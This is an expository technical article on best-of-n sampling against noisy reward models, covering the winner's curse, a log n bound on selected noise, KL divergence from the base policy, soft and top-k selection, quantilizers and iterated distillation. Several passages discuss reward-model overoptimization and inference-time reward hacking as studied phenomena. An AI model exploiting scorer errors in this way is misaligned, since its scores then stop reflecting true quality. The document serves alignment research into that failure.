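# Best-of-n sampling as bounded selection against a noisy reward

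## What best-of-n sampling does and what counts as noise

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better outputs from a language model without retraining it. The model produces n outputs for the same prompt, a separate scorer grades each one, and the user receives the one with the highest grade. The method is also called rejection sampling or reranking. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the default recipe for improving a model's behaviour at run time.

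The grades are estimates and contain errors. An output can rank first because it is good or because the scorer overrates it, and a larger batch gives more chances for a large overestimate. But the procedure only picks one output out of n. That choice carries at most log n of information, which limits how much scorer error the winner's grade can contain, unless the errors have heavy tails.

### The procedure

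1. Draw n outputs independently from the base policy, which is the model seen as a probability distribution over outputs for a given prompt.
2. Compute a proxy score s for each output.
3. Return the output with the highest s, breaking ties at random.

The scorer is usually a reward model, a second network trained to predict which of two outputs a person would prefer. It can also be a language model with grading instructions, or a test suite for code. The definition in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) covers both human preference and correctness in mathematics and programming. Gui and colleagues point out that rescaling the scores doesn't change which output wins, as long as their order stays the same.

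Best-of-n sampling generates its n outputs independently, so a computer can produce them all at once, and no output's score affects how the others are sampled. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, uses scores to update the model's weights and then samples from the updated model.

At run time, the method requires n generations and n scorings per answer. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that it requires no extra training. Developers also use it to produce training data, then fine-tune a model on its own top-scoring outputs.

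### Early work

The analysis of best-of-n began at OpenAI with Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They trained a reward model on human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They used it mainly for reinforcement learning, but used best-of-n to test how far different scores could be optimized before quality fell. Human preference peaked sooner, and at a clearly lower level, when they optimized for ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary, than when they optimized for the learned reward models.

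A year later Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, in *WebGPT*, built a version of GPT-3 that answered questions using a text-based web browser. They sampled 4, 16 or 64 answers and kept the one that their reward model ranked highest. People preferred the largest model's best-of-64 answers to its single answers 68% of the time. When the model was instead trained by reinforcement learning against the same reward model, people preferred its answers to the same baseline 58% of the time. The comparison was uneven because best-of-64 used far more computation per answer and could visit many more websites. Nakano and colleagues also suspected that their reward model was more robust to best-of-n than to reinforcement learning, because much of its training data came from best-of-n outputs.

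In April 2022 OpenAI used this result in a post on Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The post treats best-of-n as a clean setting for studying the law because it is easy to estimate from samples both the average true reward of the winners and the KL divergence (defined below), which measures how far selection has moved the outputs. It uses the formula log n − (n−1)/n for the KL divergence. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) then measured the effect at scale in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and saw true reward rise with n and later fall. They credit the formula to an appendix by Stiennon and colleagues.

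### True reward, proxy score and error

Write r for the true reward of an output, meaning how good it really is, and s for its proxy score. The difference is the error e, so that

s = r + e.

r and s must be on the same scale to be compared, so Gao and colleagues shifted each of their reward models to give the base policy an average score of zero, then rescaled the scores. Nobody observes r directly. In the summarisation project, even the researchers who wrote the quality criteria agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons. Many experiments avoid this problem by using a large "gold" reward model in place of r.

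Here are five invented outputs for one prompt.

| Output | True reward r | Error e | Proxy score s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | −0.8 | 4.2 |
| B | 6.5 | −0.4 | 6.1 |
| C | 5.5 | +1.5 | 7.0 |
| D | 4.0 | +0.6 | 4.6 |
| E | 6.0 | −0.9 | 5.1 |

The errors average zero, so the mean score and the mean true reward are both 5.4. Best-of-5 returns C, whose score is 1.6 above the mean. Of that 1.6, 0.1 is true reward and 1.5 is error. B is the best output, but it loses because the scorer overrates C. Even if the scorer had made no error on B, B would have scored only 6.5, below C's 7.0.

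Had C's error been +0.4, B would have won with a score that understated its quality. The pattern still holds on average, because raising one output's error while everything else in the batch stays fixed can turn that output from a loser into a winner, but never from a winner into a loser. If each error is independent of the true rewards and of the other errors, high errors are therefore over-represented among winners, and the expected error of the winner is at least zero even though each individual error has mean zero. That expectation, E[e of the winner], is the selected noise.

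Economists know the effect from auctions as the winner's curse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to best-of-n. The highest of many proxy scores tends to exceed the quality of the output, just as the highest of many bids tends to exceed what the item is worth. In *The optimizer's curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) gave the effect its name in decision analysis and showed that the chosen option is on average worth less than its estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased. In their example, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth exactly zero, and their estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation one. The highest estimate then exceeds the option's true value by 0.85 on average. When candidates are equally good, the one that wins is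 the one with the largest error, as Arbuzov (2026) notes in *Decision System Engineering*.

The effect can be large in practice. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, let language models rewrite their own instructions, four rewrites per round, and kept the best rewrite whenever it beat the current version on a small set of test items. The final score exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out items by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 test items, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. This loop does more than best-of-n, since it repeats the selection and reuses the items, but the smaller excess fits the simple model because more items make the score less noisy, which leaves less error to select.

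### Fresh noise and fixed error

The letter e covers two things that behave differently, and a simple test separates them: score the same output again.

Fresh noise is the part of a score that can change when the same output is scored again. A tired rater might give a summary five points today and six tomorrow. A language-model judge samples its verdict, and a test suite may draw new random inputs for each run. The score of an output y is then s = r(y) + ε, where r(y) stays fixed and ε is drawn again at every scoring.

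A trained reward model is normally a deterministic function, so its error e(y) = s(y) − r(y) is fixed for a given output y, and scoring the output again does not change it. The summarisation reward model of Stiennon and colleagues had a fixed error that favoured longer summaries. When people edited a summary to improve it and the edit made it shorter, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, against 76.4% for human evaluators.

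A reward model's error on a given output is fixed, and it looks random only because the outputs are random. When the base policy draws y, the error e(y) becomes a random quantity with a mean and a standard deviation σ. The image-generation experiments in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) show the same effect. The accuracy figures for the reward models have no error bars, since a second run would reproduce them exactly. The best-of-n figures do have error bars, which come entirely from redrawing the candidates by taking 200 random subsets of each size n from 50 images per prompt.

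Many scorers have both. For pass-or-fail verdicts, *RAR^2* (2026) gives a formula that splits the variance. Let q be the probability that the judge passes a given response. The variance of a single verdict is then

Var(q) + E[q(1 − q)],

where Var(q) reflects stable differences between responses and the other term is fresh noise. If half the responses pass with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.3, the stable part is 0.09 and the fresh part 0.15, so most of the variance would change on a second scoring.

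Real judges can be nearly that unsteady. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models scored the same responses 50 times each, and 44.7% of the variance in scores came from the judges' own randomness. The paper attributes the other 55.3% to differences in quality, but that share would also include any stable bias, such as a preference for long answers. It also includes differences between questions. Best-of-n compares answers to one question, which probably differ less in quality, so the judges' randomness may well account for a larger share of the variance there.

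Averaging k independent scores divides the variance of the fresh noise by k but leaves the fixed error unchanged. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found this pattern in a pre-registered study in which 12 language models graded 2,377 school essays, at least three times each. Repeated calls made the scores stable but did not bring them up to human accuracy. The judges also differed in strictness by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. This difference in strictness is harmless in best-of-n, because only errors that vary between outputs affect the choice. A judge that takes 100 points off every candidate still picks the same winner, so we can assume without loss of generality that e has mean zero under the base policy.

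Rescoring the winner separates the two in the same way. Shah and Li (2026) observe in *Holdout Best-of-N* that with a random judge, the top score can climb with n even when all candidates are equally good. Their remedy is to choose the winner with some scores and report its quality with others not used in the choice. This removes the inflation caused by fresh noise, though the judge may still disagree with people. The remedy doesn't help with a deterministic reward model, because rescoring the winner gives the same score.

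Russo and Zou (2016), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, define noise as whatever changes when the data are collected again. Rescoring the same outputs changes only the fresh noise, so only that counts. Drawing a new batch of n outputs also changes the fixed errors, because the outputs are different, so a theorem about selection under noise can cover both.

Fresh noise and fixed error still affect the outputs differently. If all outputs are equally good and the scorer has only fresh noise, the winner's score is inflated, but the winner is in effect a random draw from the base policy, so selection only wastes computation. Fixed error changes which outputs are selected. For example, if a reward model overrates length, best-of-n returns longer text. Fixed error may also depend on the true reward, as when a scorer is least reliable on bad answers. Gao and colleagues use independent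 noise as their simplest model of a proxy, but Gui and colleagues caution that the errors of neural reward models may depend on both the true reward and the prompt.

### Units and definitions

All logarithms here are natural, so the unit of information is the nat. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. A fair coin flip carries one bit, or 0.693 nats.

Entropy measures how uncertain a random choice is. If option i has probability p_i, the entropy is −Σ p_i log p_i. A uniform choice among eight options has an entropy of log 8 ≈ 2.08 nats. A choice between two options with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 has an entropy of about 0.325 nats.

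Mutual information measures how much knowing one random quantity tells you about another. It equals the entropy of the first quantity minus the average entropy that remains once the second is known. If a friend reports a fair coin flip and gets it wrong one time in ten, the report provides 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats of information about the flip. In best-of-n, the two quantities are the winner's index and the list of the n errors.

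KL divergence compares a new distribution with an old one by averaging the logarithm of new probability over old, with the average taken under the new distribution. OpenAI gives the example of sampling until an output falls in a chosen subset, where the divergence equals minus the logarithm of the subset's original probability. If the subset is the top tenth of outputs, the divergence is log 10 ≈ 2.30 nats.

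An error e with mean zero is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if E[exp(te)] is at most exp(t²σ²/2) for every number t, which means that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. An error of +1 or −1 with equal odds is sub-Gaussian with σ = 1. At t = 1, for example, E[exp(te)] is 1.54 and the bound is 1.65. A sub-Gaussian error exceeds 3σ with probability at most exp(−4.5), about 1.1%. Normal and bounded errors are sub-Gaussian, although for some bounded errors σ has to be larger than the standard deviation.

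### The question

Suppose that one output in fifty triggers a flaw in the scorer and receives far too high a score. A batch of 64 contains at least one such output 73% of the time. If only one output in a million triggers the flaw, the probability falls to about 0.006%, however extreme the score would be. A larger n makes rarer errors more likely to appear in the batch, and the rarest errors can be the largest, so the noise in the selected output can grow with n.

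## How much information the choice of one sample in n can carry

Selection can inflate the winner's error only if the choice depends on the errors. An output picked at random has an average error of zero, however large the batch. Mutual information measures how strongly the choice depends on the errors.

Let T be the index of the winner, from 1 to n, and let "errors" be the list e₁, …, eₙ. Russo and Zou call I(T; errors) the "information usage" of a selection rule. They also call it bad information usage, because it measures how much the choice depends on noise rather than signal. In best-of-n it is at most log n.

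### The proof

1. By the definition of mutual information,

   I(T; errors) = H(T) − H(T | errors).

2. The remaining entropy, H(T | errors), cannot be negative, because T takes finitely many values and −p log p is at least zero for every probability p. Therefore

   I(T; errors) ≤ H(T).

3. Let pᵢ be the probability that output i wins. H(T) is the average of log(1/pᵢ) with weights pᵢ. The logarithm is concave, so an average of logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality):

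   H(T) = Σ pᵢ log(1/pᵢ) ≤ log Σ pᵢ(1/pᵢ) = log n.

   An output that can never win drops out of both sums, which only lowers the total.

Together these give I(T; errors) ≤ H(T) ≤ log n.

| Samples n | Limit in bits | Limit in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 4 | 2.77 |
| 64 | 6 | 4.16 |
| 100 | 6.64 | 4.61 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 6.93 |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 13.86 |

Each doubling of n adds one bit, since log 2n = log n + log 2. Increasing n from 16 to 1,024 takes 64 times as much computation and adds six bits.

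The same argument covers any choice from a finite list. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, apply it to training runs, where picking one of eight trained models by checking their answers introduces at most three bits of information about which answers are correct.

### When the choice carries the full log n

Russo and Zou give an example that reaches the limit, in which the errors are independent draws from one normal distribution and the rule keeps the largest. Several features of this example are essential to reaching the limit, though the normal shape isn't.

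H(T) equals log n when every output is equally likely to win. This is always true of best-of-n, because the n outputs are independent draws from the same base policy and ties are broken at random.

I(T; errors) equals H(T) when the errors alone determine which output is chosen. This requires a deterministic rule, since any randomness in the choice adds uncertainty that the errors don't explain. The errors must also have a continuous distribution, so that exact ties have probability zero. If two equally good outputs each get an error of +1 or −1 with equal odds, they tie half the time, and if ties are broken at random, the choice carries half a bit about the errors instead of one. Finally, the outputs must have the same true reward, because otherwise the choice depends partly on real quality.

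When the true rewards are equal and the choice is deterministic, the errors alone determine which sample is chosen. The choice then carries the full log n of information if the errors are also independent, identically distributed and continuous.

### What the limit covers

The proof holds for any scorer, from a short script to a network with a trillion parameters, and for any outputs, from single words to whole programs. The scorer's errors can depend on one another in any way. If a scorer stores each score as a 32-bit number, 64 scores take up 2,048 bits. But the scores affect what the user receives only by determining which one of the 64 outputs is returned, and that choice carries at most six bits.

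*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) uses this kind of counting to study analysts who repeatedly return to the same dataset. If k bits describe everything an analyst has learned from the data so far, there are at most 2^k possibilities for what the analyst does next. For any distribution of the data, the chance that the next analysis misleads is then at most 2^k times the chance for an analysis fixed in advance.

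Mutual information is an average, but a similar limit holds for individual events. *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) uses max-information, a worst-case counterpart of mutual information. If it equals k bits, the dependence between data and choice can multiply the probability of any event by at most 2^k. In best-of-n, each output has a 1/n chance of winning before scoring, and scoring can raise that chance to at most 1, a factor of n. If a random output triggers a flaw in the scorer with probability p, the winner does so with probability at most np. This bound is useful only for flaws rarer than 1 in n, since otherwise np is at least 1.

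The limit of log n applies to the winner's index and to anything computed from it without looking at the scores again. A developer who also reads the scores may learn more. Mao and colleagues likewise note that their three bits exclude whatever the full scores would reveal.

Russo and Zou show that the total information an analyst gains over repeated steps is the sum of what each step reveals, given the steps before it. Each round of Hu and Tang's self-improvement loop chose among five versions of the instructions. If the model's only feedback is which version won, a round reveals at most log 5, or 1.61 nats, about the errors in the test scores. Ten such rounds could reveal up to 16.1 nats, the same maximum as a single choice among 9.8 million candidates.

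### Using less information by choosing at random

Adding randomness to the choice raises H(T | errors) and so lowers the mutual information. The simplest way is to rank the n outputs by score and pick one of the top k at random, each with probability 1/k. Suppose again that all outputs are equally good and the errors are continuous. By symmetry H(T) is still log n. Once the errors are known, k candidates remain equally likely, so H(T | errors) = log k, and

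I(T; errors) = log n − log k = log(n/k).

With n = 100 and k = 10, this gives 4.61 − 2.30 = 2.30 nats, or 3.32 bits, half as much as best-of-100 uses. Setting k = 1 gives best-of-n again, and k = n gives a random draw from the base policy, which uses no information.

Best-of-10 and a random pick from the top 10 of 100 both use log 10, or 2.30 nats, of information, but best-of-10 gets a lower average score. Russo and Zou show why in their appendix with an argument that splits the 100 outputs into ten groups of ten. Taking the best of a randomly chosen group amounts to best-of-10, and the ten group winners cannot average more than the ten highest scorers of the 100. When all outputs are equally good, the difference in score is entirely error, so two rules can use the same information and select different amounts of noise.

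*New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, announced Jessica Taylor's work on "quantilizers". A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of its options, ranked by how well they meet a goal that may leave out something its operators care about. Taylor's example is making money on the stock market with no regard for causing a crash. Top-k selection approximates a quantilizer with q = k/n and uses −log q nats of information.

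Top-k selection has a sharp cutoff. The outputs ranked tenth and eleventh may have almost the same score, yet one can win and the other cannot. Russo and Zou propose a smoother rule, Gibbs selection, in which output i wins with probability proportional to

exp(sᵢ/λ),

where λ is a temperature. They derive it as the most random choice that still reaches a given average score. A small change in the scores can replace the winner of best-of-n, but it only slightly shifts the Gibbs probabilities.

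Here is Gibbs selection at λ = 1 for the five invented outputs from the earlier table.

| Output | Proxy score | Error | Probability of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.2 | −0.8 | 0.036 |
| B | 6.1 | −0.4 | 0.238 |
| C | 7.0 | +1.5 | 0.586 |
| D | 4.6 | +0.6 | 0.053 |
| E | 5.1 | −0.9 | 0.088 |

The entropy of these probabilities is 1.14 nats, compared with 1.61 for a uniform choice among five. In this batch the rule therefore uses 0.47 nats of information about the scores, while best-of-5 uses 1.61. Averaged over batches, the entropy difference is the mutual information between T and the scores. The information about the errors cannot be larger, because the errors affect the choice only through the scores. The expected error of the chosen output falls from 1.5 to 0.71, and its expected true reward rises from 5.5 to 5.68 because B, the best output, is now chosen about a quarter of the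 time. In a batch where the top scorer was the best output, the same randomness would lower the true reward.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) applies this rule to language models. As λ approaches zero, the rule turns into best-of-n, and as λ grows it approaches the base policy. At a fixed temperature, a larger batch eventually stops making the selection sharper. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, derive a formula that makes this precise when the scores lie between 0 and some maximum R:

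log( n / (1 + (n − 1) exp(−R/λ)) ).

Soft best-of-n sampling chooses one of n outputs with probability proportional to exp(r/λ), where r is the output's reward score and λ is a temperature. If the scores span a range of R, no output can be chosen with probability above 1/(1 + (n − 1) exp(−R/λ)). The choice therefore carries at most ln(n/(1 + (n − 1) exp(−R/λ))) nats of information, and the same bound applies to the KL divergence from the base policy. With scores from 0 to 10 and λ = 5, the bound is 1.94 nats at n = 100 and stays below R/λ = 2 nats for every n. In ordinary best-of-n sampling, the choice carries another bit each time n doubles.

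A selection rule that uses less information also uses less of the signal. Russo and Zou simulated a search for 1,000 real effects hidden among 100,000 null ones, and compared 100 finds chosen by Gibbs selection with the top 100. Gibbs selection greatly reduced the inflation of the reported values. It was about as accurate as taking the top 100 when the real effects were strong, but found fewer of them when they were of medium strength. Both rules did badly when the effects were weak.

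Experiments with AI models show a similar trade-off. Aminian and colleagues sampled answers from a small language model and used another model's verdicts as the true reward. With a weak reward model, quality fell at large n, and Gibbs selection reduced the loss. In a constructed example with up to 80 samples, Khalaf and colleagues found that a well-chosen temperature weakens the winner's curse. But the right temperature depends on the scorer's errors, which the developer usually doesn't know. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested Gibbs selection with 75 candidates on models that control robots. No single temperature was best on both performance measures for every type of scorer error, and the paper calls the benefit modest.

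### Why information is not yet reward

A choice can carry a lot of information about the errors without favouring large ones. Russo and Zou construct a rule that uses only one candidate's error to decide which of the others to pick. With 17 candidates and independent errors, the rule can use the first candidate's error to pick among the other 16 with equal odds. The choice then carries four bits about the errors, but the chosen candidate's error averages zero.

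Conversely, a little information can accompany a large change in reward. Mao and colleagues point out that one bit is enough to choose between a perfect candidate and a poor one. The amount of information doesn't depend on the size of the errors. If all outputs are equally good and every error is multiplied by 1,000, the same output wins and the choice still carries log n nats, but the selected error is 1,000 times larger. Cubing the errors also preserves their order, and therefore the winner, but it turns normal errors into heavy-tailed ones. Converting nats into units of reward therefore requires an assumption about the scale and tails of the errors, for example that they are sub-Gaussian with a known σ.

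## How far best-of-n moves the outputs from the base policy

The limit of log n applies to the choice of a winner, not to the outputs that users end up with. Anyone who receives best-of-n outputs is in effect sampling from a new policy, one that favours high scores. If the scores are continuous and each output always gets the same score, the KL divergence of this policy from the base policy depends only on n:

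K_n = log n − (n−1)/n.

With discrete outputs, ties or fresh noise, K_n is only an upper bound. Stiennon and colleagues gave the formula in a footnote without proof, but the derivation is short.

### Deriving the formula

1. Replace each score with its quantile u, the share of base-policy outputs that score no higher. An output at u = 0.9 scores at least as high as 90% of what the model produces. The quantile of a random output is uniform between 0 and 1. Higher scores have higher quantiles, so the same output still wins.

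2. The winner's quantile is below u only if all n quantiles are, which has probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the winner's density, n·u^(n−1). The base policy has density 1 everywhere, so best-of-n multiplies the probability of an output at quantile u by n·u^(n−1).

3. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor among winners:

   ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) log(n·u^(n−1)) du = log n + (n−1) E[log u of the winner].

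4. If u is the winner's quantile, then uⁿ is uniform between 0 and 1, and the logarithm of a uniform variable averages −1. The average of log u is therefore −1/n, and the divergence is log n − (n−1)/n.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses the same quantiles and integral for models with finitely many outputs.

The first step removes any dependence on the distribution of the scores. An invertible transformation that preserves order changes neither the ranking nor the divergence, which is the same reasoning *Measuring Dependencies of Order Statistics* (2020) uses for a related problem. Normal scores and heavy-tailed scores therefore give the same K_n. A perfect scorer and one whose fixed scores are unrelated to quality also give the same K_n, because the KL divergence doesn't distinguish movement towards better outputs from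 movement towards overrated ones.

| Samples n | log n (nats) | K_n (nats) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 1.40 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 3.62 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 5.91 | 0.999 |
| 60,000 | 11.00 | 10.00 | 0.99998 |

Aminian and colleagues write the formula as log n − 1 + 1/n, which makes it easy to see that its difference from log n approaches one nat as n grows.

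The formula also saves work because it requires no sampling. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) measured how far a fine-tuned model had moved from GPT-3 by sampling 2,000 texts and computing their likelihoods under both models. For best-of-64, it used the formula to get 3.17 nats.

### Why K_n is almost one nat below log n

Best-of-n picks the winner's index T by comparing all n scores, and this choice can carry the full log n nats of information. The KL divergence depends only on the winning output, so it leaves out information about the losing outputs, which accounts for the nat by which it falls short of log n.

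Output 3 wins in exactly 1/n of all possible lists of n quantiles. Conditioning on its win restricts the distribution over lists to a subset of probability 1/n, so the KL divergence of the restricted distribution from the original is log n nats.

The chain rule for KL divergence, which *Complete Diagrammatic Axiomatisations of Relative Entropy* (2026) uses to break divergences into parts, splits this movement between the winner and the losers. The winner's quantile moves by K_n. If that quantile is u, every loser must lie below u, so each loser's quantile is uniform between 0 and u instead of between 0 and 1. This moves each loser by log(1/u), which averages 1/n nats, and there are n − 1 losers. Hence

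log n = K_n + (n−1)/n.

Best-of-n discards the outputs it doesn't select, which reduces the divergence from the base policy by (n−1)/n nats. Processing the selected output afterwards cannot recover this loss, because putting two distributions through the same processing step never increases the divergence between them. *Functional inequalities from the fundamental limits of Bayesian estimation* (2026) includes this result, the data-processing inequality, as a lemma.

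In best-of-2, the rejected sample accounts for 0.50 of the 0.69 nats, more than the selected sample does. In best-of-1,000, the 999 rejected samples together account for just under one of the 6.91 nats.

### Compared with sampling from the top 1/n

The KL divergence of best-of-n from the base policy is roughly log n. OpenAI notes that one can guess this value by treating best-of-n as if it sampled from the top 1/n of the base policy's outputs. The value is exact for a quantilizer with q = 1/n, which samples only from the top 1/n and multiplies the probability of each output there by n.

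Best-of-n is less strict, because a batch of ten contains no output from the top tenth 35% of the time, and the winner then comes from below the top tenth. The two methods change the probability of an output as follows when n = 10.

| Quantile of the output | Factor under best-of-10 | Factor under top-tenth sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 1.34 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 6.30 | 10 |
| 1.00 | 10 | 10 |

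Best-of-10 reaches the factor of 10 only at the very top. Its average log factor is therefore lower, at 1.40 nats instead of 2.30.

The method Beirami and colleagues call "rewind-and-repeat" can sample exactly from the top 1/n by drawing outputs until one passes a threshold. If a random output passes with probability w, the method needs 1/w draws on average and has a KL divergence of log(1/w) from the base policy. Its output scores higher than a random base-policy output with probability 1 − w/2. For best-of-n with continuous scores, this win rate is n/(n+1), since the selected output loses only if the random output it is compared with is the best of all n + 1.

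| Method | Average draws | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 10 | 1.40 | 90.9% |
| Threshold at the top 10% | 10 | 2.30 | 95.0% |
| Threshold at the top 24.6% | 4.1 | 1.40 | 87.7% |

The threshold wins more often than best-of-10 with the same number of draws, but it moves the outputs further from the base policy. When both have the same KL divergence, best-of-10 wins more often but needs more than twice as many draws. Beirami and colleagues also conclude that best-of-n makes better use of KL divergence, while the threshold makes better use of computation. Using the threshold requires the developer to know in advance which score marks the top tenth for each prompt.

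A developer who doesn't know w can still estimate the threshold method's KL divergence from the number of draws. Beirami and colleagues show that if draw M is the first to pass, 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M−1) is an unbiased estimate. A pass on the fourth draw gives 1.83 nats and a pass on the first gives zero, so the estimate is useful only when averaged over many runs.

Best-of-n uses KL divergence efficiently because its factor can be written as

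n·u^(n−1) = n·exp((n−1) log u).

Best-of-n exponentially tilts the base policy, reweighting it by exp(score/temperature), where the score is log u and the temperature is 1/(n−1). Tilting gives the highest expected score for a given KL divergence, so no policy within K_n nats of the base policy has a higher average log u than best-of-n. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2025), in *BOND*, point out that log u falls steeply towards the bottom of the ranking, so best-of-n puts more weight on avoiding bad outputs than on finding the best ones. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, also connect best-of-n to reinforcement learning through an order-preserving transformation of the reward.

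Tilting the base policy by the original score usually gives a different policy from best-of-n. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that for continuous scores the two policies coincide only if the scores have a maximum b and the probability of a score below l falls exponentially with b − l. Normally distributed scores don't meet this condition, so best-of-n does not get the highest possible average score for its KL divergence from the base policy.

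### A second proof, using exponential variables

*Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) derives K_n from exponential random variables instead of quantiles. A standard exponential variable exceeds x with probability e^(−x).

1. Any distribution of scores can come from a standard exponential variable through a transformation that never reverses the order. Applying the transformation to the largest of n exponential variables therefore gives the largest of n scores.

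2. The largest of n exponential variables is below x with probability (1 − e^(−x))ⁿ. Dividing its density by that of a single exponential variable gives n(1 − e^(−x))^(n−1).

3. Substituting u = 1 − e^(−x) turns the KL divergence into the integral from the earlier derivation, so it equals K_n.

4. Converting the exponential variables into scores, and the scores into outputs, cannot increase the divergence. K_n is therefore an upper bound for best-of-n, and it is exact if both conversions are reversible.

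The integral is the same, but the last step makes the proof more general. Beirami and colleagues assume that the model has finitely many outputs, each with a different score. Mroueh allows continuous outputs, such as images from a diffusion model, and lets several outputs share a score. The proof then also requires best-of-n to keep the base policy's proportions among outputs with the same score. Breaking ties at random ensures this.

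The data-processing inequality also holds for other measures of divergence, so Mroueh gets bounds for those too. The bounds are exact when the scores are continuous and no two outputs have the same score.

| Measure | Formula | n = 10 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | log n − (n−1)/n | 1.40 | 3.62 |
| KL divergence with the policies swapped | n − 1 − log n | 6.70 | 94.4 |
| Chi-squared divergence | (n−1)²/(2n−1) | 4.26 | 49.3 |
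| Total variation | n^(−1/(n−1)) − n^(−n/(n−1)) | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 | log(n²/(2n−1)) | 1.66 | 3.92 |

Total variation is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two policies assign to the same set of outputs. For n = 10, the gap is largest on the top 23% of the base policy's outputs by reward, which contain the best-of-10 output 92% of the time.

Swapping the policies in the divergence means averaging over ordinary outputs from the base policy instead of those selected by best-of-n. Most ordinary outputs are almost never selected from a large batch, so this divergence grows roughly in proportion to n. For example, a median output is about 10²⁸ times less likely under best-of-100 than under the base policy.

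Rényi divergences are a family of measures that give more weight to large probability ratios as their order increases. The divergence of order 1 equals K_n. As the order goes to infinity, the divergence approaches log n, the logarithm of the largest factor by which best-of-n can raise any output's probability.

### How slowly the divergence grows

For large n, K_n is close to log n − 1, so moving the outputs by K nats takes about e^(K+1) samples. Each additional nat multiplies the number of samples by 2.7. The largest batches Stiennon and colleagues used, of 2,048 summaries, correspond to 6.6 nats. Ten nats take about 60,000 samples per prompt, and 20 nats take 1.3 billion.

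OpenAI reports that in settings such as summarisation, reinforcement learning could typically reach a KL divergence of about 10 nats from the base policy before the true reward began to fall. It therefore considers best-of-n suitable only for small amounts of optimisation.

Equal KL divergences don't mean equal improvements. Stiennon and colleagues compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning at the same average score from the reward model. Human judges found the outputs similar in quality, yet the policy trained by reinforcement learning had moved further from the starting model. Reinforcement learning can also change a policy in ways that don't raise the score, such as altering its phrasing, and those changes add to the KL divergence. Best-of-n avoids such changes because the score alone determines how much more or less likely an output becomes.

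### Repeated rounds

A developer can reach a larger KL divergence without drawing huge batches by training a model to imitate best-of-n, a process called distillation. If the imitation is exact, a single sample from the new model has the same distribution as a best-of-n winner. The developer can then run best-of-n again on the new model's outputs.

Applying best-of-n to a model distilled from best-of-n, with the same scorer, is equivalent to best-of-n² on the original base policy. Suppose n² base-policy outputs are divided into n groups of n. Each output of the distilled model is equivalent to the winner of one group, and the best of the n winners is the best of all n² outputs. In terms of quantiles, the distribution is uⁿ after one round and (uⁿ)ⁿ = u^(n²) after two. Sessa and colleagues extend the rule to M rounds, which are equivalent to best-of-n^M. Sixteen rounds of best-of-2 are therefore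 equivalent to best-of-65,536, which is 10.1 nats from the base policy.

Each round of best-of-10 moves the outputs 1.40 nats from where that round began. After two rounds, they are K_100 = 3.62 nats from the original base policy, which is more than the 2.81 nats from adding the two rounds' divergences.

Two rounds of best-of-n are not equivalent to one round of best-of-n² if the scorer changes between rounds. A reward model retrained after the first round would rank some outputs differently, so the final choice would no longer be the best of the n² samples under a single ranking. Fresh noise in the second round has the same effect, because the first-round winners get new scores.

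Exact distillation is also hard. Sessa and colleagues estimate an output's quantile by comparing its score with those of other samples, and they warn that a larger n makes the target more sensitive to errors in this estimate. If an output's true quantile is 0.90 but the estimate is 0.95, the factor u^(n−1) for best-of-16 is 2.3 times its true value. For best-of-2 it is only 6% too large, which is one reason to prefer many rounds with a small n.

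Sessa and colleagues trained models to imitate best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 on a summarisation task. These models soon stopped improving, and those with smaller n stopped sooner. Models trained in repeated rounds of best-of-2 or best-of-4 kept gaining reward, and at a given KL divergence their reward was essentially the same as that of the single-round models. The rewards came from the reward model used for training, so we can't tell from them whether true quality also kept rising.

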